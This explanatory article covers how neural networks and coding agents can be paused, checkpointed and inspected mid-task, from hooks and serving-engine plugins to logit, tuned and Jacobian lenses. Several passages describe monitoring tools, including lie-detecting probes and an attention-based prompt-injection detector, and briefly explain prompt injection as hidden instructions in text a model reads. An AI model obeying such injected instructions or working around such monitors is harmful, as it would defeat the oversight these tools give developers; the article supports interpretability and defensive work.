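# Pausing and inspecting neural networks and AI agents in the middle of a task

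## What a running model or agent consists of, and where it can be stopped

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using constants (the weights) set during training. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores each possible next piece of text. An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that carries out the actions the model writes down, such as running a command or changing a file. Pausing one of these systems means stopping it partway through a task so that it can continue later. Researchers want to do this to find out how a model arrives at an answer, while operators want to prevent a harmful action or free the hardware for another user.

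Where to stop depends on how the system runs, and a small repair job in a codebase is enough to show that.

### One task, three loops

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes in its developer documentation how Claude handles the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts holds source code, and the tests are short programs that check whether the code works. Claude first replies with a request to run the tests. The software around it runs them and returns the output, which lists three failures. Claude then requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file. It next requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests, and this time all three pass. Claude then writes a sentence reporting the fix, and the run ends because that reply contains no request.

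The outermost loop is the agent loop, in which the model proposes an action, the agent program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Developers also call the agent program a scaffold or harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the whole conversation, including earlier actions and their results, with every new request, so little has to persist on the model's side between actions. The state of the task is stored in the conversation text, which the agent program keeps and adds to, and in the files on the user's machine.

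A second loop runs inside each reply. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as an integer. The model computes a score for every token that could come next, a routine called the sampler picks one (usually with some randomness), and the model runs again with that token added. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced vLLM, a serving engine that runs a model for many users at once. The paper divides the work of producing a reply into two phases. In the prompt phase, all the tokens are already known, so the hardware can process them in parallel. The generation phase produces tokens one at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

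The innermost loop is the forward pass, one run of the input through all the network's layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, according to the Llama Team's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If a model of that size did the repair job and its replies totaled 500 tokens, the task would take about 500 forward passes and 16,000 layer steps, and the agent program would regain control only four times.

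### Inside a layer

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes on the way from input to output. Activations depend on the input, unlike weights, which stay the same from one run to the next. Most activations disappear as soon as the next step has used them.

The most important activation is the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the identity of the token at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has 128,256 entries in *LlamaConfig.cs*, Microsoft's settings file for the Llama models.

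Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. At position $i$ it multiplies the vector $x_i$ by three weight matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query with the keys at its own position and all earlier ones, and takes a weighted average of the values there, a calculation that Kwon and colleagues also set out:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + \dots + e^{s_{ii}}}, \qquad o_i = w_{i1} v_1 + \dots + w_{ii} v_i$$

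Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, the score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to one. A layer runs many of these computations in parallel, each with different matrices. Each one is called an attention head, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 per layer. In the repair job, attention lets the names of the three failing tests, printed thousands of tokens earlier, influence the token the model is computing now. The feed-forward part of the layer works on each position separately.

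Both parts add their output to the residual stream. In the notation of Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) restates, the update has two steps:

$$x' = x + \sum_{h} h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x')$$

The symbol $x$ stands for the residual streams at all positions, $h(x)$ for the output of one attention head and $m$ for the feed-forward part. The new residual stream is the old one plus the attention output plus the feed-forward output, and the feed-forward part reads the stream after attention has added to it. The formula leaves out a rescaling of the vector before each part reads it. The additions happen in a fixed order, so a pass through 32 layers has 64 convenient places to stop, two per layer.

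Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when a new token arrives. A serving engine stores them in the key-value cache and computes only the new token's entries at each step. Without the cache, the engine would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

### Halting, reading, stepping and editing

Programmers have long used debuggers to pause ordinary software. The programmer marks a line as a breakpoint, and the program runs until it reaches that line and halts. The programmer can then read the value of any variable, run one more line and halt again (single-stepping), or change a variable's value and let the program continue. Halting, reading, stepping and editing are separate abilities, but they're easy to think of as one because a debugger offers them all in the same window.

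A language model can be paused or inspected without doing both. Serving engines routinely halt and resume requests without reading the model's activations. For example, when vLLM runs out of GPU memory, it suspends the requests that arrived last and continues them later, as Kwon and colleagues explain. Reading without halting is just as common, since many applications display a reply while the model is still producing it.

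A researcher can also edit activations without halting the model as a debugger would. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library that lets a researcher specify in advance which activations to save and which to overwrite. The pass then carries out those instructions as it runs from beginning to end, without waiting for a person to look at a value and decide what to do next.

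An agent can also halt when there isn't much to read. Anthropic's documentation notes that a limit of two turns would have stopped the repair job before the edit. The record would then hold the test failures and the contents of two files, but not the edit, because the model wouldn't have produced it yet.

The comparison with a debugger is weakest when it comes to reading values. A programmer chose each variable's name, which usually indicates what the value is for, whereas the 4,096 numbers in a residual stream have no names. Halting a forward pass and printing them is simple, but the printed numbers alone don't show what they represent.

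### What a saved state has to contain

A checkpoint is a saved state from which a run can resume instead of starting over. (In training, the word also refers to saved weights.) A fork is a second run started from a checkpoint, usually with something changed. If the weights and software stay the same, what a checkpoint must contain depends on which of the three loops the halt interrupts.

Suppose a forward pass is halted after layer 16, while the model is computing one token of its edit to auth.ts. Layers 17 to 32 still need the residual stream at the current position (4,096 numbers, or 8 KiB at two bytes each) and the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens. The first 16 layers have finished using their part of the cache for this token, but they will need it for the next one, so it must be saved too. Everything else those layers computed can be discarded, because later layers read only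 the residual stream and the cache. A halt during the prompt phase requires saving more data, because many positions pass through the layers together and each has its own residual stream.

Between tokens the requirement shrinks a great deal. The last pass is over and its residual streams have served their purpose. What remains is the sequence of tokens so far and, with the sampler's settings, its random state. Samplers draw on a generator of pseudo-random numbers, and the generator's internal state determines which numbers come next. If nobody saves that state, the resumed run can pick a different token from identical scores. (A sampler that always takes the highest-scoring token has no random state to lose.)

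The cache is optional here because it can be recomputed from the tokens. Kwon and colleagues describe two ways for a serving engine to bring back a suspended request. It can copy the cache to the computer's main memory and reload it later, or it can discard the cache and recompute it. Recomputing is faster than the original generation because the tokens are all known by then, so the engine can process them as one long prompt in a single prompt phase. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) describes the same choice and adds that the engine must find free memory for the cache before restoring it, and may suspend the request again after only a few new tokens.

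The sizes explain why engines bother with the choice at all. For each token the cache holds one key and one value for every key-value head in every layer. Llama-3.1-8B economises by letting its 32 attention heads share 8 key-value heads. Each head works with vectors of 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers, and Microsoft's file lists a number format that takes two bytes. That gives

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB per token.}$$

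A coding session of 100,000 tokens, which fits within the model's limit, takes up about 13 GB of cache, compared with about 16 GB for the model's weights. The tokens themselves, at four bytes each, take up 400 kilobytes, roughly 33,000 times less than the cache. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 126 layers, the cache takes up about 52 GB, while the list of tokens stays the same size.

Between actions, the model's share of the state is again just text, though some of it may be encrypted. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. A checkpoint has to include this list, since the model will receive it next. The agent program can store and return the encrypted item without being able to read it.

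The rest of the state lies outside the model. If the user tried to return to the moment before the edit by deleting the last few entries from the conversation, auth.ts would stay edited. The model would then run on a record in which three tests fail, while on the disk they pass. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for saving and restoring the environment in which a coding agent works. It starts from the problem that commands that delete files or install packages have effects on the disk that changing the conversation can't undo.

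The files have to be saved along with the memory of any programs the agent has started, because the two have to match. Restoring only the files leaves a running program with the contents of versions that no longer exist, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have since changed. Dong and colleagues therefore save both together, after the agent has finished one action and before it begins the next.

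The system restores only the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent's commands run. Some actions that reach outside it, such as downloading a package, are harmless to repeat. But a write to a remote database remains unless the people who run the database have provided a way to reverse it. The agent's state is therefore easiest to read when it is stopped in the outer loop, but also hardest to save in full. Stopping inside a forward pass leaves gigabytes of unlabelled numbers, which a computer can copy exactly.

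Researchers and developers disagree about where pausing is worthwhile. Some would stop inside the forward pass and work on the raw activations, since a hook (code attached to a point in the network) can reach any of them. Others want those activations translated into words before they try to interpret anything. A third group prefers to read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Many agent developers would stop between actions, with a checkpoint before each change to the world. Sceptics doubt that any single pause can show the whole computation, partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

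## The view that every intermediate value can be stopped at and read

The case for stopping inside the forward pass starts from the fact that a neural network is a computer program. Every number it computes is held in a chip's memory, at least briefly. Whoever runs the program can log, copy or overwrite that number, then run the rest of the calculation from there. The AI researcher Nora Belrose based what she called "the white box argument" on this fact in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay about a government moratorium on AI research. She wrote that developers have "full read-write access" to neural networks' internals and can analyze and manipulate them "at essentially no cost".

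Belrose contrasts networks with brains. EEG and fMRI pick up only coarse traces of firing neurons, such as electrical activity and blood flow. Implanted electrodes can record single neurons, but they cover a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion. A neuroscientist also can't return a person to the state they were in ten seconds ago, silence one neuron and check whether their answer changes. Researchers routinely do this with networks, and apart from small numerical differences, the second run matches the first up to the point of the change.

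Belrose cared about this access mainly because of training. Backpropagation, the standard training method, uses the network's internal values to calculate how each weight should change, and it works even if nobody knows what they represent. So she was arguing about control, and didn't claim that a person who stops the network will understand what they find. She and Quintin Pope made the case again in the essay "AI is easy to control". *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) responds to it at length. In the comments on that response, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks agreed that white-box access gives people an advantage with networks that they lack with other humans. Few critics deny that people have this access, but they mostly reply that it doesn't amount to understanding the network.

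The claim about cost is roughly right for a researcher with a private copy of a small model, but until recently it was badly wrong for a large model that serves many people at once.

### Halting a pass with a hook

Most researchers run networks in PyTorch, a library for Python. A PyTorch model is made of nested modules. Each layer is a module, and so are the attention and feed-forward parts inside it. Running the model means calling the modules one after another. A hook is an ordinary function that the researcher attaches to a module. When the pass reaches that module, PyTorch calls the function with the activation and doesn't continue until the function returns. If the function returns a new value, the pass continues with that value instead. A researcher can put a breakpoint inside the function and hold the pass there for as long as they like, so the comparison with a debugger is exact,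 at least for halting.

In a short example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and attach a hook inside the feed-forward part of layer 16 (the seventeenth of 32, since Python counts from zero). Researchers call the values in the middle of that part neurons, and the hook sets three of them (numbers 394, 5490 and 8929) to 10 at the last token position. The remaining layers run as usual on the altered values, and the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes only six lines of code when written with a hook, though one prompt can't establish that these neurons stand for falsehood in general.

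Hooks in a notebook are enough as long as the model fits on one machine. For larger models, Anthropic built an in-house tool called Garçon, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described. Garçon loads a model onto a server, with one process per GPU, and names each place in the model where a researcher can intervene. The researcher writes a function for one of those places and sends it to the server. The processes then run the forward pass in lockstep, and the function saves the activation, replaces it or leaves it alone. In one example, a function sets a single neuron in layer 4 to zero. Garçon took about 1,000 lines of code on top of what Anthropic already had, and the company's interpretability researchers came to use it for nearly all their work.

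Elhage and colleagues also explain why Garçon doesn't record every activation for people to browse later. Researchers can log any number in a large model, but logging all of them would produce an impractically large amount of data. In Llama-3.1-8B, saving the residual stream at all 64 stopping places takes 64 × 8 KiB = 512 KiB per token, or about 52 GB for a coding session of 100,000 tokens. Attention weights take far more space, because each head computes one for every pair of a token and an earlier token. The model has 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads, so the same session produces about five trillion attention weights, which would fill 10 terabytes at two bytes each.

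Garçon runs the researcher's code next to the model, so the code can shrink the data before sending anything back. For example, a function searching for the pieces of text that activate a neuron most strongly can keep a running top ten while millions of examples go through, and return only those ten. Elhage and colleagues estimate that sending back the full activations would make this kind of search orders of magnitude slower.

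Anthropic kept Garçon internal, but outside researchers could use TransformerLens, which Nanda and Bloom released in 2022. It provides its own versions of popular models with the access points built in.

### Taking turns with the model

With NNsight, researchers don't have to write hooks themselves. The 2024 version turned the researcher's code into a graph of instructions before the model started. The current version, according to its documentation, extracts the code from the researcher's script and runs it alongside the model in a separate thread, a sequence of instructions that a program runs in parallel with others. If the code needs the output of layer 6, its thread waits while the model runs in the main thread. When the model reaches layer 6, a hook passes the output to the code. The main thread then waits until the code either requests another value or finishes.

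This is single-stepping, done by a script instead of a person pressing a key, so order matters. The nnsight project page tells users to write their instructions in the order the model will reach them.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues state the underlying constraint formally. They treat the forward pass as a graph in which values lead into operations and operations produce new values. An experiment is a second, smaller graph, and two kinds of link join it to the model's. A getter carries a value $v_i$ out of the model into an operation $a'_j$ of the experiment. A setter carries a value $v'_k$ of the experiment back into an operation $a_l$ of the model. For every getter and every setter, the rule is

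$$a_l \not\rightsquigarrow v_i \quad \text{and} \quad v'_k \not\rightsquigarrow a'_j,$$

where $x \rightsquigarrow y$ means that some path in the graph leads from $x$ to $y$.

The rule prevents cycles. A researcher who reads layer 20 can't use that value to change layer 10 in the same pass, because layer 20 already depends on layer 10, so they would need a second pass. Taken literally, the rule also forbids editing an early layer and then reading a later one to see the effect, which is harmless. The current library allows this. The first example on its project page sets the output of the first layer of GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, to zero and then reads the seventh.

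Adding `remote=True` to the same script runs it on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service that keeps large open models loaded and accepts NNsight experiments over the internet. Several researchers share one copy of a model, so none of them has to load the weights or own the GPUs.

### Why serving engines get in the way

All of this assumes one researcher who is in no hurry. A serving engine such as vLLM has to serve many users quickly, and the techniques that make it fast remove most of the places where a hook could act. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain three of these techniques in *Origami*.

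The engine assembles a new batch for every forward pass, combining some users' prompts with other users' half-written replies, and lays all the tokens end to end in one table. A hook attached to layer 16 receives the whole table and must identify which rows to act on. Halting the pass to examine one user's tokens would also halt processing for everyone else in the batch.

The CPU normally directs the GPU by launching kernels, the small programs that each carry out one step of the pass. Launching them individually takes time, so the engine records the entire sequence once for each of a fixed set of batch sizes, then replays the recording without involving the CPU between steps. The recording is called a CUDA graph, after CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. It fixes the size and memory address of everything in it. An ordinary PyTorch hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so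 it doesn't run between layers during a replay.

Attention weights are missing for a different reason. The standard way to compute attention writes out the full grid of weights and reads it back, which is slow for long texts. FlashAttention, the method that serving engines use by default, gets the same result without ever holding the grid. For each query it goes through the keys in blocks and maintains a running maximum $m$, a running sum $\ell$ and a running output $O$. With $s_j$ for the score of key $j$ and $v_j$ for its value, each new block $B$ updates them to

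$$m' = \max\left(m, \max_{j \in B} s_j\right), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad O' = e^{m-m'}O + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j-m'} v_j.$$

After the last block, $O/\ell$ is the weighted average that the layer needs. The final weight of any key depends on the complete sum $\ell$, which isn't known until the end, and by then the kernel has folded that key's score into $O$ and discarded it. The white-box argument therefore needs a small correction. Every value the network computes can be read if someone arranges for it, but a fast implementation may never compute a value that appears in a textbook description of the network.

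The remaining obstacle is model size. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, so engineers divide it among many GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix, a run of consecutive layers, or some combination of the two. An activation may then exist only in pieces on several machines.

### Reading at full speed

Three recent tools put the access back into vLLM, and they give up different things to do it.

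vLLM-Lens is an open-source plugin that reads and edits only the residual stream. vLLM keeps a record of where each request's tokens start in the batch, and the plugin uses that record to apply each user's instructions to the right rows. Split models turn out to be manageable as well. When several GPUs share a layer, they add up their partial results, so each of them ends up with an identical copy of the residual stream. The plugin makes an edit on all of them and saves a reading from just one.

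vLLM-Lens's developers timed it on 1,000 replies from OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, while saving one layer's activations for every token. It was 8.1 times as fast as plain hooks in Hugging Face's Transformers library, 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of NNsight and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM alone. The developers had tuned the plugin on the same cluster they used for the comparison, and a newer build of NNsight matched it in a provisional test on a single GPU, so the gap with NNsight may not last. They also ran three lie-detecting probes (small classifiers trained on activations) on Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, and processed 371 test samples in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs.

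vLLM Hook, from IBM, goes after the CUDA graphs. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, build the capture step into the recording itself, so that each replay also copies the chosen activations into a reserved piece of memory. For attention, the tool saves the queries and keys and recomputes the weights afterwards, for a few selected heads. One of its uses is to detect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. The example settings for one of IBM's Granite models list 41 heads and only the query of the last token. Even for a prompt of 100,000 tokens, that comes to about four million attention weights instead of trillions. The tool then measures how much of the attention goes to the original instructions, and a low share suggests an attack.

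Origami, a system by Blum and colleagues, also puts the reading and editing code into the CUDA graph, but it lets one part of the pass depend on another. In their running example, the code compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored vector. If the two are similar enough, it adds a second vector at layers 15 to 23, which pushes the model towards refusing the request. The comparison and the edit happen on the GPU within one pass. A table with one bit for each pair of request and tool determines which requests' tokens each tool acts on.

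For attention weights they wrote FlashInspect, a modified FlashAttention kernel. It relies on the fact that most uses need only the large weights, those above some threshold $\tau$. While the kernel goes through the blocks, it keeps every key for which

$$\frac{e^{s_j - m'}}{\ell'} \ge \tau.$$

The left side is the key's share of the total so far, which can only shrink as more keys come in. A key that is below the threshold when the kernel reaches it will therefore stay below it. The kernel keeps every key whose final weight passes the threshold, plus some that fall short, and a second kernel removes the extras once the final sum is known. Because the weights for one query add up to one, at most $1/\tau$ of them can pass. With a threshold of 0.01, the limit is 100 per query, however long the text is.

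Blum and colleagues tested nine tools of this kind on models ranging from 8 billion to 123 billion weights and measured an average throughput loss of only 1.84%. Editing a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the time between tokens by 1.2% with Origami, 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. FlashInspect added 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the attention weights. The team was measuring its own system, and its figures don't closely match the 20% for vLLM-Lens, which had to save a vector for every token. But they do make Belrose's "essentially no cost" a fair description of simple readings on a live server, which it wasn't when she wrote it.

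Heavier analysis takes more time and memory. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation down into a much longer list of features. Running five of them, each on a different layer, increased the time between tokens by 13.5% to 42.8%, depending on the model. In a test with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, they also took up 11.5 GB of memory on each GPU that would otherwise have held other users' caches. Origami lets operators switch such tools off when they aren't in use. Switching takes microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM with different settings takes 28 seconds for an 8-billion-weight model and drops every request in progress.

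Origami doesn't let a researcher pause the model partway through a pass. Anyone who wants an edit at layer 15 to depend on layer 12 has to write the condition in advance, in a form that the GPU can evaluate. Origami's compiler enforces a version of NNsight's ordering rule by rejecting any conditional edit whose condition isn't computed at an earlier layer. The lack of a pause hardly matters for monitoring, since no person could react within a pass that takes a fraction of a second. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for still needs the slower tools, and will usually prefer a private copy of the model anyway.

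### Freezing the whole process

A cruder kind of pause stops everything and leaves the choice of what to read for later. *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, by Hao, Hegde and colleagues, describes a command that does this in the serving engine vLLM. The command was built for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model repeatedly attempts a task and a trainer adjusts the weights according to the results. vLLM has to load the new weights while some replies are half-written. Previously, operators could either abort those replies or wait for them to finish. The new "keep" mode stops the scheduler, the component that assembles each batch, and holds the unfinished requests until someone tells it to resume.

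Even this simple stop can go wrong on a large system. When a model is spread over several engines, a forward pass may need all of them. If one engine has paused while another has just begun a pass, the second waits for the first, and the system can lock up. Hao and colleagues fixed this with a two-stage pause. Each engine stops scheduling its own work but still joins any pass that another engine has started. Every 32 steps, the engines check whether all of them have reached this state, and if so they stop together. The halt can therefore come dozens of steps after the command, and it always falls between passes. The pause is usually made to swap the weights, so a slightly different model continues the reply by design.

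Operating-system tools can freeze a program more completely. CRIU, a widely used open-source program, saves a running Linux process to disk and restores it later, but by itself it does not save the GPU's state. Earlier attempts to include the GPU intercepted and logged every call a program made to it, then replayed the calls on restore, which slowed the program down. *CRIUgpu* (2025) extends CRIU with plugins that use newer functions in the NVIDIA and AMD drivers to capture the GPU's memory directly.

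Doubleword's *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* demonstrates the tool on a toy program, a counter that exists only in GPU memory. One request to the counter returns 101. The tool then freezes the process and removes it from GPU memory. After the process is restored, the next request returns 102. Doubleword used the same mechanism to restore a server for a model with 122 billion weights in a few seconds.

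Companies want snapshots mainly to start servers faster. A new server normally has to load the weights and record its CUDA graphs before it can answer requests. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* reports that a normal start takes about a minute and a restore about ten seconds, depending on the storage and the GPU. In *NVIDIA Dynamo Snapshot*, Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026) got a prototype running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to start in under five seconds. One of their techniques is to unmap the key-value cache, which suits a fresh server with no conversations in progress. A snapshot that keeps the cache to preserve a half-finished task takes up about 29 GB for Llama-3.1-8B and a session of 100,000 tokens.

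A snapshot can also be taken without stopping the program, though this is harder on a GPU than on a CPU. The program may overwrite data before the snapshot has copied it. On a CPU, the operating system can catch such writes through its control of memory pages, but GPUs bypass the operating system for speed. *ParallelGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts which regions of memory each kernel will use and checks the predictions as the program runs. Its reported performance is orders of magnitude better than that of earlier operating-system-level systems.

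Whole-process snapshots support the white-box argument about copying and rerunning, but they help little with reading intermediate values. The saved file contains every user's tokens and caches in one undivided block of memory, and finding one activation in it requires the same knowledge of the model's layout as using a hook.

### Who can look inside a closed model

Every tool described so far needs either the model's weights or a server whose owner agrees to run the researcher's code. The commercial services for the leading closed models offer neither. Customers send and receive text while the activations stay with the company, so Belrose's "we" in practice means the developer.

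In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues named the secrecy of commercial models and the cost of running large ones as two barriers to outside research. They examined 184 papers on the internals of open models and found a wide gap between the models people studied and the best ones available. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%. The cost barrier has since fallen a good deal, now that a plugin can read a trillion-weight open model on 16 GPUs, but commercial models are as secret as they were.

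Developers use this access themselves. Blum and colleagues cite Anthropic's examinations of model internals before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the probes that Google runs in Gemini. Outsiders can read what the companies publish about this work, but they can't rerun it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues propose that companies keep their weights private but accept outside experiments in a standard format, much as NDIF does for open models. The technology for this exists, and companies can decide whether to offer it.

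## The view that internal states can be translated into words

A hook gives a researcher 4,096 numbers with no indication of what any of them is for. Several research groups have built methods that turn those numbers into text. If the methods work, a person could stop a model partway through a task and read what it is working on, without first learning how the model arranges its activations. Anthropic developed the two newest methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its short introduction to one of them, compares activations to brain activity, which also encodes thoughts in a form that is hard to decode. Anthropic argues that trained researchers still had to interpret complex output from earlier tools, whereas anyone can read a paragraph of English.

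### Decoding before the last layer

The simplest translation borrows a part that every language model already has, the fixed matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies this matrix to a residual stream from an earlier layer. (Logits are the raw scores, before the model turns them into probabilities.) With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ for the matrix, the readout is

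$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)),$$

where norm is the usual rescaling and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The result ranks the tokens the model would produce if all the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine learning site Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", which does not name the spider. The display began at layer 15, and the top tokens in its lower layers were fillers such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

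The logit lens reads every layer using the last layer's encoding, which fits earlier layers less well, so early layers come out as noise. The encoding differs between layers because each layer can change how the stream represents information it already contains, as well as adding more. For example, the direction that represents a spider at layer 10 may not be the one that produces the word "spider" at layer 34.

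The tuned lens, from 2023, is meant to correct for this. It fits a separate linear map for each layer, trained to make the decoded scores match the model's final output as closely as possible. But someone who stops a model at layer 20 wants to know what is there, and the map is trained to predict where the computation will end. If activations about a web-spinning animal usually lead to "eight", a map that decodes them directly as "eight" does well. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe this problem and report that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. They preferred even the plain logit lens for looking at internal computation.

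A sparse autoencoder starts without a vocabulary and learns a long list of directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$. It is trained to reproduce each activation as a weighted sum of these directions, $h \approx f_1 d_1 + \dots + f_n d_n$, in which nearly all the weights $f_i$ are zero. Researchers call the directions features, and in good cases a feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as chocolate in recipes. A feature can also capture something that has no convenient one-word name. The network doesn't name its features, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and write a label. Training a full set of autoencoders for one model is also expensive, which *J-Space* mentions as a barrier for groups outside the large companies.

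### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It keeps the last step of the logit lens and adds a correction for the layers in between. Unlike the tuned lens, it gets this correction by measuring the effects of changing the activation.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at position $t$ and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, so a single matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes the relationship. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, this matrix would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million.

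A Jacobian computed on one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to talk about a concept with whatever that particular text does with it. The method therefore averages over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the text models are trained on:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Each layer has one such matrix, which researchers compute once and reuse for every later reading. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's own last step:

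$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, this is the same as the logit lens. The top-ranked words are those the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, uses the name Michael Jordan to explain why it matters that the J-lens considers later tokens. A model looks up basketball at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word, so a method that considers only the next token will tend to miss it.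 When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the J-lens to a single token, it did only slightly better than the logit lens on their tests.

Nanda also explains why a tiny nudge works better than the tuned lens's fitted map. A map fitted to the final layer picks up everything that usually goes with basketball, including conclusions the model hasn't computed yet. An infinitesimal nudge is too small to set off further processing, so the output is closer to what the activation contains at that moment. The Gemma test fits this account. On the spider prompt, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, before the logit lens had shown it. At layer 25, the J-lens's list shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

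The paper's introductory example asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model's reply only counts to five. The researchers use a grid that shows the top-ranked word at each token position and layer, and they can follow a chosen word's rank across it. The words they followed show the model identifying the task as counting and then tracking its progress, first with "halfway" and later with "done", neither of which appears in the prompt or the reply. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top while the model writes the numbers. In the last few layers, the next token of the count replaces all of these words.

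That change near the end is typical. Gurnee and colleagues give each layer's depth as a percentage. Up to about 38%, the readings are mostly noise. Between about 38% and 92%, they make sense, and the same concept often ranks first from one token to the next. Beyond 92%, they mainly show what the model is about to write.

The noise in the first third could mean that there is nothing there to put into words, or that the lens can't pick it up. The researchers acknowledge that most of the measurements behind these boundaries can't settle the question, because they use the lens. In one test without it, they fed the model a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the proportions. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country until the blend reached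 a threshold, then jumped to the other. So something in the model does change at that depth, although the lens may still be missing concepts in earlier layers.

### The J-space

A ranked list is a poor inventory of what an activation contains. Every token has its own direction in the residual stream, given by a row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. With the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, that would be 128,256 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many of them nearly coincide, so near-synonyms crowd the top of the list, and there are endless ways to write any activation as a sum of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for a short description,

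$$h_\ell \approx c_1 v_1 + \dots + c_k v_k, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad k \le 25,$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are directions picked from the full set. They call the set of all points that have this form the J-space. It isn't a separate part of the network, since the same 4,096 numbers carry both the J-space content and everything else.

The researchers arrived at the limit of 25 by adding directions one at a time until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at around 25 for a typical activation. Several of these directions can relate to the same idea, so the model may have fewer than 25 ideas at once. After it had read only the word "shark", for example, the list already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who also wrote for the commentary, cite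 a later analysis that found one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total.

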